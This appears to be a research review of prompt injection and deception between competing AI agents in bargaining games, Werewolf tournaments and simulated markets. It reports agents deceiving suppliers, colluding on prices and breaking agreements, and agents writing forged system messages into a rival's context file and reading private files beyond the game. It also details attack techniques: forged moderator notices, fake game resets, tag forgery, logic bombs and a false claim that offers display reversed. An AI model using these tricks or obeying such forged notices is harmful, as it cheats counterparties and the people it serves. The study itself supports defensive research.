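Inject+Voss finished second, but the injected message was only part of its strategy. The prompt also made the agent name every term, which according to Pungas prevented a common cause of failure. It made the agent answer offers with a question that invites a better one, and hold out until the rival stopped improving its offer. Holding out could by itself gain a lot against a polite model that tends to concede a little in each round. The competition included no version of the agent without the injected message, so its results can't separate the effect of the injection from that of the other tactics.

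Another agent's results weakly suggest that stubbornness wasn't enough. The Art of the Deal was prompted to use ruthless tactics, including lies and threats, but had no injected request. MIT Sloan reports that rivals routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. But it also insulted its rivals, which Inject+Voss did not, and Inject+Voss was told never to end a conversation. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show that the injection caused the gap.

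The published sale shows that the message could work, since the buyer's reply is hard to explain otherwise. It doesn't show how often the message worked, because the researchers chose it as an illustration, and Pungas gives no counts either. The researchers promised to release all the transcripts once a journal had accepted the paper, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published it. Anyone with the transcripts could count how many rivals filled in the form and compare their prices with those of the rivals that refused. That comparison would be imperfect, because the rivals that refused probably had more careful prompts and would have bargained harder anyway.

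The researchers say they did not systematically analyse injection and similar tactics, and that their data could not support a full evaluation of them.

Inject+Voss sent the same fixed message to agents with 196 different prompts and still finished near the top, so its success can't have depended on a weakness in one participant's wording. But all those prompts ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model Pungas had refined his approach against. The competition therefore doesn't show how it compared with other models of its time, or how a current model would respond. Later work gives some reason to think the weakness outlasted that model, because the optimised players of Wang and colleagues in 2026 also asked for a rival's minimum in some of their messages.

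## What did players do in Werewolf tournaments that let them impersonate the moderator?

The Inject+Voss request was formatted like an official form but still written in the voice of a negotiator. In a Werewolf tournament run by the AI company Sentient three months earlier, the organisers explicitly allowed players to pose as the moderator.

### Sentient's tournament and its rules

The final of the AGI-thon tournament took place in San Francisco on Saturday 9 November 2024. Nadkarni and colleagues date it to October 2024 in their later analysis, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because one of the organisers opened the event's forum on 2 November (Ben, 2024, *About the AGI-thon*). Teams received the code on 3 November and could enter an optional preliminary round on 8 November.

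Sentient's *AGI-thon* home page lists 150 participants and eight winners. Teams programmed the agents, and the organisers ran hundreds of games between them. Each game had eight players and the same roles as the version described earlier. Team 14's developer counted nine players, but the organisers' records of later games fit eight exactly.

Every agent had to run on Llama 3.1 70B, with no internet access. Teams could run games against sample agents on their own computers, so an attacker could test a message on the model every rival would use. A reply could have at most 200 words, and the organisers asked for fewer than 100.

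According to the organisers' main page, *About*, an agent's win rate rose whenever its side won. Agents lost points for failing to vote or to reply in time. If teams tied, judges would compare their points from live demonstration games, their agents' efficiency, and their creativity or reasoning.

The rules allowed any tactic except crashing the game or hacking the software that ran it. Players could trick other agents however they liked, "even if that means trying to impersonate the moderator". They were not allowed to hack the real moderator to learn everyone's role, which the organisers said wouldn't work anyway.

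The organisers wrote this rule for developers, and it is unclear whether the agents saw it. *Rules for Agents* puts it under the same heading as the instructions presented to agents, while the main page separates them. If the agents received only the instructions, their prompts contained no warning that moderator notices might be fake, unless their developers had added one.

### How a speech could look like an official notice

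The moderator announced deaths in the same public room where the players debated, so a player could imitate those announcements. The moderator also sent private messages to individual players, and the werewolves had a private group, but no player could send a rival a private message.

The game software recorded who posted each message, but whether the model could identify the speaker depended on each team's code. Sentient gave all teams two sample agents. The simpler one collected the whole chat history and asked the model for a response. The other had the model note what was new in the recent messages, draft a reply, and check whether the draft revealed its role. Both included rivals' exact words in the model's input. Even if a team's code placed the speaker's name before each speech, a forged notice at the end of a speech could be a hundred words away from that name.

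An agent could still have spotted some forgeries by the channel they appeared in. The real moderator collected night actions from the werewolves, Seer and Doctor in private, so it had no reason to ask anyone to state a role in the public room.

### Team 9's points system

In some games, Team 9's agent made an ordinary statement and then added a fake moderator message announcing a special points system for that game. When the agent was a werewolf, it told villagers they would earn the most points by pretending to be werewolves and getting voted out early. When it was on the villagers' side, it used the points system to encourage werewolves to expose themselves.

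The agent also asked the other players to begin their next message with a phrase acknowledging the system. Team 9 wanted this to lead more players to adopt the system, and it could have worked in two ways. An agent that wrote the phrase would see it in the chat history on its next turn as its own earlier statement. The other agents would see several players apparently accepting the system, although all of those players were relying on the same forged message.

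The forged points system didn't contradict the agents' instructions, whereas the false surplus formula in the splitting game contradicted a rule in the receiver's prompt. The Werewolf instructions stated how each side wins but didn't mention points, so a model could read the forged notice as an addition to the rules. The tournament also had a real scoring system outside the game, which made an announcement about scoring more plausible.

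The message is damaging because it changes a player's goal. A werewolf normally takes care to hide its role, but if it believes that confessing earns points, it can use the same care and reasoning to work out how to get itself expelled.

A simplified calculation shows how much one believer matters. On the first night the werewolves kill one player, leaving two werewolves and five others for the first debate. Assume the Doctor never saves anyone and the group expels a random player each day. Let V(w, g) be the villagers' chance of winning at the start of a day with w werewolves and g others.

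- V(1, 2) = 1/3, because the group has one chance to pick the werewolf out of three players.
- V(1, 4) = 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or about 47%. The group either finds the werewolf at once or loses a villager that day and another that night.
- V(2, 3) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13%. The group has to find a werewolf immediately, and then the second one the next day.
- V(2, 5) = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, or about 23%. This is the villagers' chance at the first debate.

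If one werewolf believes the forged notice and confesses, the group expels it and the villagers' chance of winning doubles from 23% to 47%. If both confess, the villagers win on the second day. When a werewolf sends the notice, one villager who pretends to be a werewolf and gets expelled cuts the villagers' chance from 23% to 13%. If a second villager does the same the next day, the werewolves win. Real werewolves avoid voting against each other instead of voting at random, so the villagers' true chances would be lower, but a single player who believes the notice would still change them a great deal.

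The message also reaches everyone at once, whereas an injection in a bargaining game reaches one opponent. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of believing it, a werewolf addressing five villagers has a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of fooling at least one, and a villager addressing two werewolves has a 19% chance. In this tournament the readers weren't independent because they all ran on the same model, so a message that fooled one agent would probably have fooled others that received the raw text.

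Agents that didn't believe the message could still be influenced by those that did. *Team 6 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, by the winning team, reports that agents tended to follow one another when voting, so an early vote for a player made others more likely to suspect that player.

### Commands, invented memories and private messages that nobody sent

Team 5's agent used direct commands instead of a false rule. According to *AGI-thon Werewolf Agent Team 5 Implementation*, the agent used them as a werewolf to make other agents "mindlessly repeat the name of an innocent person", hoping that the group would vote that person out. This is effective because the name works as an accusation in the debate and as a valid answer when the moderator asks for a vote, even if the receiving agent believes nothing about the accused player.

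Team 5 expected ordinary play to give little advantage because it considered Werewolf "such a human game". It assumed that many rivals would send jailbreaks, the players' word for injections aimed at another player's agent. As a villager, its agent tried to make werewolves confess and then voted against those that did. The team reasoned that nobody in this version of the game had an incentive to pretend to be a werewolf, but Team 9's forged notice created one. In a game with both agents, Team 5's villager could have helped expel the villagers that Team 9's werewolf had fooled.

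*Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes a slower process. The developer thought that the players had too little information for clever deduction to help much, and aimed only to avoid being voted out. The agent began by always claiming to be the Seer and accusing a random player. The developer then ran it against the sample agents, read their reasons for suspecting it, and added a line to answer each one:

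- The other agents found an early Seer claim suspicious, so the agent began to explain that revealing the Seer early was the best strategy.
- They distrusted it when it went silent, so it pointed out that it could speak only once a day.
- They disliked direct accusations, so it claimed that another player, chosen at random, had made the accusation the day before.
- They noticed when it voted differently from the rest, so it started to vote with the majority.

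The same process produced the invented conversations and the claim to be a second Seer. In one test game, the real Seer had identified the agent as a werewolf, and the group was ready to expel it. The agent then claimed to be a second Seer, and the group expelled someone else. The developer reports that the sample agents almost never voted the agent out.

Team 14's agent, unlike Team 9's, spoke as itself even when it cited the moderator, so checking who sent the message would reveal nothing wrong.

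The agent in *Team 13 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, by Hu, Kanodia and colleagues, began every round by claiming that the Seer had privately messaged it to confirm that it was a villager. The game had no private channel between the Seer and another player, so any agent that checked the list of channels in its instructions could have dismissed the claim.

*Team 1 submission* describes an agent that published fake "inner thoughts" estimating every player's likely role, in which it always gave itself a 100% chance of being a villager. The team expected other models to take these thoughts as genuine. This is a milder form of the forged chain of thought described earlier, since it imitates the sender's private reasoning rather than the receiver's. When the agent was a werewolf, it didn't know its own role during public debates, to prevent accidental confessions. This would also have stopped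 it from confessing in response to a forged rule.

### The organisers' three groups

Nadkarni and colleagues sort the jailbreaks they saw into three groups. In the first, "feigning official authority", a false moderator announces a points system that closely matches Team 9's.

In the second group, forced role disclosure, an agent announced new rules in the moderator's name. Werewolves had to pretend to be villagers, which they would do anyway, and everyone else had to state their real role in public. If all the players obeyed, the Seer and the Doctor would identify themselves, while the two werewolves would stay hidden among six players claiming to be ordinary villagers. The werewolves would then know whom to kill at night, and the villagers would have learned almost nothing.

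The third group is the fake game reset described earlier. A points system gives the other players a new goal, but a reset is also meant to remove the old one.

The groups overlap, because the points system and the forced disclosure both depend on a forged moderator and an invented rule. They also leave out several attacks that the teams describe. Team 14's false memories and Team 13's imaginary private message fit none of the three groups, although they too misled rivals about facts that could be checked against the rules or the transcript.

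### Forged host messages in the Taotian challenge

Players also forged official messages in a second tournament in 2025, which used stronger models. Taotian Group, the part of the Chinese company Alibaba that runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, held this AI Werewolf challenge at its annual technology festival. Alimama Tech's *How to Build a High‑Scoring AI Werewolf Agent*, published in July 2025, summarizes one prize-winner's account. This player came first in the practice round and third in the final, with an agent that combined DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

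Each game had six agents: two werewolves, two villagers, a Prophet (the equivalent of the Seer) and a Witch, who could save one player and poison another. A speech could have at most 240 characters, and an agent had 60 seconds to respond. If it failed three times within an hour, the organisers' system took it offline. The contest lasted 96 hours.

Players in this challenge injected fake messages from the host, as the moderator was called, inside XML-like tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark the parts of a document. The author's own prompt put the game history between a pair of such tags and, as a defence, used tags to mark genuine system information.

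The tags imitated a distinction between host and player messages that the software had probably already made. The challenge seems to have run on whoisspy.ai, an Alibaba platform whose Werewolf game has the same roles and time limits, although its current speech limit is 1,500 characters. Alimama Tech explains in the rules that the platform sends host notices and players' speeches to an agent's code as different types of message, and that a speech carries the speaker's name. A rival cannot change the type, but the agent's developer has to combine all these messages into one text for the model, where a forged tag inside a speech can look much like a real one.

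Villagers have less time to recover from a forged host message in a smaller game. After the first night, two werewolves face three other players, unless the Witch saves the victim. If a forged message then leads the group to expel one of those three, the werewolves equal the others in number and win on the first day.

The author also experimented with "logic bombs", messages that make a rival's model reason for so long that it runs out of time, but didn't use them in the final. Under the three-failure rule, such a message could have removed a rival from the contest. It is unclear whether Sentient's ban on crashing the game would have covered logic bombs, since they stop one agent rather than the game.

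### How often the forgeries worked

Neither tournament has a published success rate for any single attack. Nadkarni and colleagues describe what the jailbreaks were meant to do but not how many rivals obeyed. They removed the jailbreaking agents before running the roughly 1,000 games for which they report win rates.

The players wrote most of the remaining evidence. AGI-thon teams had to post their descriptions by 7 p.m., half an hour before the final started, so a description posted on time could explain a plan and report private tests but not results from the final. Team 5 presents its main assumptions as hypotheses that "may or may not be true". Team 14's write-up gives its final placing, so at least part of it was written after the final, but the success it reports for the attack was in games against the sample agents. Teams also knew that judges might use the descriptions to break ties,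 partly on creativity.

Counting confessions in the transcripts wouldn't be enough to measure the attacks, because some werewolves would have confessed without a forged notice. When Nadkarni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B without extra training, many players disclosed their roles too early or even voted against themselves. Measuring the effect of a notice would require running the same games with and without it.

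The closest available experiment used a related game, "Who is Spy", on whoisspy.ai. Five of the six players are civilians who receive the same secret word, and the sixth is a spy who receives a different one. The players take turns describing their words without saying them, then vote on who the spy is. A player who says its own word commits a foul and is out of the game.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *WiS*, gave the spy one of two forged system messages and compared the results with those of games that had neither. One message claimed the game was over and told the other players to state their words openly. The other claimed the system had confirmed the speaker's innocence, and prohibited votes against the speaker.

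The forged claim of innocence was much more effective than the forged order to state the words. Across four models from 2024, civilians won 83–100% of games without a forged message, 62–92% with the order, and 19–33% with the claim. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet often obeyed the order, with a foul rate of 73%, compared with 0–5% for the others. GPT-4o voted more accurately after seeing the order, at 93% instead of 68%, possibly because such a strange message helped it identify the spy.

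Each result probably comes from fewer than 20 games, judging by percentages such as 91.67 and 18.75, so the smaller differences could be chance. The false claim of innocence had too large and consistent an effect to be chance. A forged notice can evidently decide a social game between models of that generation, but the Werewolf messages asked for different things, often from agents whose developers expected an attack.

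## Do agents find such messages when only winning is rewarded?

People wrote the forged notices in the Werewolf tournaments, and their agents only delivered them. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a program given only its own profit as feedback would find similar messages. It did, and it raised its profit against every model it faced after trying at most 60 prompts per opponent and game.

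### How the search works

Two agents play each other. Each receives a short prompt with the rules, its private figures, the format for a move, and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The target's prompt stays fixed. The other agent is the attacker, and the program improves its prompt in rounds:

1. The program writes three variants of every attacker prompt in the current pool.
2. Each variant plays several games against the target, and the program averages the attacker's surplus over those games.
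3. The four variants with the highest averages form the next pool, and the program discards the rest.
4. After five rounds, the program returns the most profitable prompt it has.

Wang and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a search method that other researchers built to find jailbreaks. They scored each attempt by the attacker's surplus, where the usual version has a second model judge how well it worked, and they gave the program no list of known attacks. The search therefore keeps whichever message earns more, whether it is an honest argument or a forged notice. The result is an adaptive opponent, meaning one improved by repeated trial against one particular target.

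GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, played the attacker in every test. After each search, the researchers ran 20 new games against the target with the best prompt and another 20 with the attacker's original prompt. The new games matter because a prompt may win a search partly through luck, in which case the games used to select it would overstate its strength.

### The four games

Each game lasts at most ten turns. On a turn, a player can send a free-text message, make a structured move such as an offer, or do both.

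- The splitting game, which economists call ultimatum bargaining, is the one described earlier, with 100 to divide and a cost of 30 for each player.
- In the auction, each of two bidders submits one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to both, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.
- In the chip rental, one day's use of an AI chip is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. The attacker is the buyer.
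- In the funding game, a project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each privately commits an amount. If the total falls short of 100, both get their money back.

Three of these games have a surplus of 40 to share: 100 − 30 − 30 in the splitting game, 80 − 40 in the rental, and 70 + 70 − 100 in the funding game. An even deal gives each side 20. If the attacker earns more than 40, the target must have accepted a deal that was worse for it than no deal, although it could always have refused and received zero.

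### What the optimised attacker won

The table gives the results for the splitting game.

| Target | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after | 95% interval | Target's surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 to 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | 63.8 to 65.1 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | 57.54 to 58.16 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | 50.6 to 59.9 | −15.25 |
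| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | 40.99 to 43.81 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | 25.28 to 52.92 | −13.1 |

The paper describes the interval as the uncertainty in the attacker's gain, but the numbers fit the final average instead. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain was 44.5 and the interval is centred on 65.

Before the search, the attacker earned about 20 against every target, which is what an even split would give it. Afterwards it averaged more than 40 against five of the six. GPT-OSS-120B played all 20 games the same way, which is why its interval has zero width. It accepted 5 of the 100 each time and lost 25 that it could have kept by refusing.

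GPT-5.2 looks like the most robust target because the attacker averaged just below 40 against it, but that average seems to combine seven outright refusals with 13 deals in which GPT-5.2 accepted roughly 10 of the 100. The two sides' surpluses add up to 40 when a game ends in a deal and to zero when it doesn't. For the other five targets the two averages add up to exactly 40, so every game ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 39.1 − 13.1 = 26, which is 65% of 40, so 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal. In those 13 games the attacker averaged 39.1 × 20/13 ≈ 60 and the target about −20. The wide interval in the table supports this reading, because 13 results near 60 and seven zeros would produce almost exactly that interval.

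The ranking of the targets thus depends on whether we measure the attacker's gain or the target's loss. The attacker gained least from GPT-5.2, but Kimi-K2 lost least, because it accepted a slightly bad deal every time.

In the other three games, the attacker's average surplus also rose against every target:

| Target | Auction | Chip rental | Funding game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
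| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

In the rental game, five of the six targets sold below cost on average. GPT-OSS-120B rented out the chip for an average of less than 20, half of what it cost to provide. In every funding game, the same model paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it, while the attacker paid nothing. The auction has no fixed sum to share, but a surplus above 25 means that the attacker won with a bid below 5. The attacker's average surplus was above 25 against three targets.

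GPT-5.2 held up better than most targets in these games, but as a seller it still kept only about 3 of the 40 available. The weakest result was for Qwen3-32B in the auction, where the rise from 14.49 to 20.49 could be partly due to chance.

### Was injection the main tactic?

Wang and colleagues conclude that their optimised player did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or injections, but their examples fit this claim poorly.

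The paper prints one example for each of its 21 groups of messages. Six of the examples tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, goals or strategy. Four more put an order under a forged official heading, such as the proctor's notice limiting bids to 3. These ten fit the usual definition of prompt injection, and the researchers used "prompt injection" in the names of three groups. Most of the remaining groups are ordinary bargaining, including an offer of an even split.

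The claim could still be true of how often each tactic appeared, because the number of groups doesn't show how many messages each one contains. The researchers grouped the messages by their wording, and a language model then named the groups. The researchers caution that the groups describe everything the optimised attacker did, including normal negotiation. They don't report what the messages in each group earned, which would be a better test of what the attacker relied on.

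The offers attached to the examples give a rough answer. In the splitting game, the two examples of plain bargaining ask for 50 and 76 of the 100. Even the larger would bring a surplus of only 46, while the attacker averaged between 55 and 65 against four targets. The examples that ask for 88 to 95 all include a forged notice or a false technical claim. One says that the software displays the two shares the wrong way round, so an offer of 5 is really an offer of 95. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the split in that example 20 times.

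The auction shows a similar gap. The only group without a false official is a double-cross, in which the attacker suggests that both sides bid around 15 and then bids 20. This earns 10 if the attacker wins, whereas averages of 24 to 29 require a rival that bids almost nothing, as the forged notices told it to. The rental is less clear, because ordinary haggling there also opened at around 20, and a stubborn buyer might have got such a price honestly.

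False authority and false rules probably produced the most damaging deals, at least in two of the games. But this conclusion rests on only one printed example per group, and the transcripts could contradict it.

The researchers argue that an adversary should be defined by outcomes, whatever its messages look like, because a security filter that searches for jailbreak wording would let through many messages that cost the target money. A drawback of this definition is that it also covers a buyer who simply bargains well against a weak seller.

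Telling GPT-5.2 to maximise profit does not always lead it to forge notices. The original attacker prompt included that instruction, and the attacker still settled for about half of the surplus in the splitting game. The forgeries came with the search, which only selects among messages that a model can already write. Recent training text contains a great deal about prompt injection. The paper describes its prompts only in outline, so it is hard to tell how far the rewriting step pushed the variants towards trickery.

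### Teaching the target from its losses

The games the attacker won can also be used to teach the target. Wang and colleagues picked out the games in which the target had accepted a loss. For the auction, where losing bidders lose no money, they took games in which the attacker earned 25 or more. They gave these transcripts to the target model, had it write a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes, and put the notes at the start of its prompt, without changing its weights.

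In the splitting game, GPT-OSS-120B's surplus against the same attacker rose from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2's from −13.1 to 9.3. All six targets went from a loss to a gain. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

However, the targets recovered only part of what they had lost. Before any search, they earned around 18 to 20 each, assuming those games ended in deals. With the notes, they earned between 1.55 and 9.3. Qwen3-32B learned from the notes to refuse a loss, but it still took a poor deal. It earned exactly 5 in every game, so it accepted 35 of the 100 each time and left the attacker with 65.

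The test also favours the defence because it reused an attack prompt that the search had tuned to the old target, whereas a real opponent could search again. The researchers did so in a preliminary rerun. They report, without figures, that the hardened targets still did well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, and that a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They did not report how the hardened targets treat an honest partner. An agent that has learned to distrust official-looking notices might also ignore a real one.

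### Thirty thousand strategies from Wikipedia

A search guided by profit tends to settle on whatever works first, and its variants may all be similar. Microsoft researchers Huang, Payne and colleagues sought variety instead in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), which describes a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller has ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefits both. The agents have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away.

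The researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and had it write roughly 12 bargaining strategies from each, about 30,000 in total. The articles covered negotiation and game theory, but also Soviet history and ancient trade routes. One strategy, based on an article about neural networks, has the buyer claim that a mathematical fault in its payment software stops it from paying more than $3. Another has the buyer cite an invented treaty that caps the price of beans. GPT-5 then played the buyer and followed one strategy at a time.

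Huang and colleagues counted how often the seller took a loss by accepting less than $4 a bean. When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without any strategy, the seller never did. When the buyer used the strategies, GPT-5 as the seller took a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a very small model, in 17.1%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have since been superseded. If GPT-5's true rate had been 0.5% even without the strategies, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 games would have been less than 1%, so the strategies probably made a difference.

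The researchers say that the strategies "consistently" compromised even frontier models, but one loss in 200 isn't consistent. The figure also isn't directly comparable to the results of Wang and colleagues, because it averages over all the strategies, good and bad, whereas they report only the best prompt their profit-driven search found against each target. A rate of 0.5% could mean that one strategy in 200 works every time, in which case a buyer who tracked results would soon find it and use it in every sale. It could also mean that every strategy works once in 200 attempts, in which case a search would gain little. The published rates don't distinguish these cases.

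The 0.5% also leaves out bad deals above cost, such as when a buyer talks a seller down from $6 a bean to $4.10 and the seller loses nearly all of its surplus.

The findings of the two studies seem to conflict on which messages work. Huang and colleagues found that models resisted familiar tactics, including appeals to authority, but fell for absurd ones. They suspect that safety training covers the tricks that fool people and neglects those people would find laughable. In the profit-driven search, forged authority worked very well. Some of the difference may come from how the tactics are labelled, since an invented treaty is itself a false claim of authority. The search also had many attempts at each target and could refine a notice's wording until it worked, while each of the Wikipedia strategies stayed as the model first wrote it.

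### Lying without a search

Both studies involved a deliberate search for the messages. In other experiments, agents simply had a goal to earn money or were rewarded for it in training. They lied readily, though mostly about facts that only they knew.

Reinforcement learning goes further than a prompt search because it changes the model itself to earn more reward. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) applied it to bargaining agents, one of which knew more than the other. Before training, the informed agent was already systematically dishonest and the uninformed agent mildly credulous. Training amplified both tendencies, even though it included a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. An ordinary language model acting as a judge could detect the lies. The rise in credulity is perhaps the more surprising result, since an agent trained for profit might be expected to learn suspicion.

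In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents in a bidding game revise their own strategies from one contest to the next. Deception was common even before any revisions. When the instructions did not mention it, five models, including GPT-5 and Grok, had deception rates of 84–94% in single-turn bidding. When the instructions allowed it, the rates were only slightly higher, at 90–98%.

The penalty for lying seems to matter more. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop in which only the seller knows a product's quality until someone buys it. A seller that advertises high quality and ships low gets the same price as an honest seller of good products but spends less on production. Sellers run by GPT-4o, a 2024 model now far behind the best, often misstated quality when only customer ratings restrained them. In a second version, sellers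 could back a claim with a deposit that went to the buyer if the claim proved false. Losing the deposit could make a false claim unprofitable, and deception fell.

Longer simulations give agents more ways to cheat. Harvard Business School researchers asked agents to run a simulated vending machine for a year and maximise its profit. The agents engaged in a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included lying and colluding, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026).

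The testing company Andon Labs runs an arena in which models operate competing vending machines at one location. Vending Times (2026) reported that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its rivals to propose a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The profit-driven search also found the tactic of proposing a minimum price and then undercutting it in auctions, but in this contest it appeared without anyone searching for it.

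The newer models tested in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, giving the kind of false account of the past described earlier. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Agents that deceived more did not reliably earn more. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, averaging a balance of $10,530 to Opus 5.5's $8,094. In the earlier contest, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs and reasoned in one of them that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

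None of these agents is reported to have forged a notice from the arena itself. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made that option easy to find. Their agents played two-player games, including an auction and several negotiations, and had access to a set of files. On every turn, the software added the text of one file to the rival's context. An agent that explored the folders could read what the file did and write in it. In the prompt, the researchers told agents to follow the rules of the game and promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing.

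Seven of the 12 models never wrote to the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of its runs of three consecutive games, and the average over all models was 3.8%. The percentages fit 35 runs per model, so the 2.9% for three of the models is one run each. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini identified the file as a route for prompt injection and planned a false system message to make its rival accept any offer, even nothing. A GLM model planned a fake system message about the value of the goods in a trading game.

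Spying was more common than forging. In 17.5% of runs on average, models opened a neighbouring file that contained both agents' private instructions. In another two-dollar game, Gemini read in that file that its rival needed only $0.50 and had invented a story to ask for more. Gemini called out the lie and offered exactly $0.50.

Roth and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the rival, from very weak to cutting-edge, but this made little difference, and which model was playing mattered far more. Forgery may have been rare partly because the agents were told to follow the rules, and writing to that file plainly went outside the game. In the arena of Wang and colleagues, an agent could forge a notice by sending an ordinary chat message, and the rules as the paper describes them did not forbid it.

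## How much do models differ in obeying a rival's message?

The optimised attacker in the profit-driven search gained far more against some models than against others. Such differences determine who gets paid in a market where the agents run on different models, as Microsoft researchers showed in a simulated market.

### A market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market for Mexican restaurant meals and another for building contractors. Each customer has a buyer's agent and each business has a seller's agent. The buyer's agent searches a catalogue, reads the names and descriptions of the businesses it finds, exchanges messages with some of them, receives order proposals and pays for one.

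Customers want one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order missing even one of these is worth nothing to the customer, and a complete order is worth twice the average price of its items. If the items cost $11 on average, a complete order at $10 leaves the customer $12 better off, and an incomplete one at the same price leaves the customer $10 worse off.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed the text of a business's description. In the control condition, the description was honest. The other five conditions used these tactics:

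- **Authority:** the business claimed invented awards and certificates.
- **Social proof:** it claimed tens of thousands of satisfied customers and quoted fake reviews.
- **Loss aversion:** it warned of food poisoning at nearby competitors.
- **Basic injection:** a forged system instruction after a fake end to the description told customers' agents always to choose this business.
- **Strong injection:** a forged emergency notice claimed that the authorities had closed one competitor and were investigating the others for fraud.

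The researchers then measured the mean payments that the manipulating business received, out of a possible 3.0.

| Buyer's model | Persuasion and fake credentials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Often diverted all payments |
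| GPT-OSS-20B | Clearly more payments | Often diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clearly more payments | Often diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Few payments to any business | Few payments to any business |

The published accounts differ on two points. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study, names Sonnet 4 in its text as the model that resisted every attack, but the chart shows Sonnet 4.5, as the paper does. A caption in the summary also describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the paper describes the two as similarly resistant. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the table is mainly evidence that attacks can have no effect on one model and completely divert another from the same period.

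Bansal and colleagues asked whether manipulation works differently when competition is high or low, but they present manipulation results only for a competitive market, so the effect of competition is still unknown. A seller with no competitors has no payments to divert, so it would gain more by getting the buyer's agent to accept a higher price. Among equally good sellers, a successful injection can raise the attacker's share of customers to 100%, from 50% if there are two sellers or from 10% if there are ten. With more sellers, more of them might also try injection, and a buyer's agent that reads several conflicting emergency notices might trust none of them.

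In a separate experiment without manipulation, the researchers gave buyers' agents up to 100 search results instead of three. Customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Sonnet 4.

### Getting paid and being obeyed

A seller can receive payments from buyers who ignored its injected text, so payments are a different measure from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the target did what the text asked. Suppose three buyers choose among three equally good restaurants, and one restaurant has planted a message telling buyers to choose it. If all three ignore the message and pick at random, that restaurant still expects one payment. If one buyer obeys and the others pick at random, it expects 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.7 payments out of three, although the attack success rate is only 33%. We need the control condition to tell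 how much of a seller's income comes from the injection.

A message can also work on an agent without earning the attacker anything. A buyer's agent that believes the forged emergency notice might avoid the competitors it names and then buy from another honest seller. Qwen3-14B gave manipulating businesses very little money, but only because it often failed to complete a purchase.

Sellers can win payments without any prompt injection. In Bansal and colleagues' market, buyers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third, so replying faster could help a seller more than offering a better meal. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, found a similar weakness when GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model had to choose an agent to book flights. The researchers duplicated one agent and repeated the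 description three times in the copy. The models chose the copy about 90% of the time, although the repeated text contained no instructions or new information.

Some messages change a market but contain no request, so they have no attack success rate in the strict sense. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) examined simulated markets in which language-model agents set companies' prices. Slanted market commentary that named no target price shifted those prices substantially, and the change spread as competitors responded.

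An agent's profit in an arena reflects the market outcome, whatever caused it, so a developer who wants to know whether a model obeys a rival's messages needs the attack success rate.

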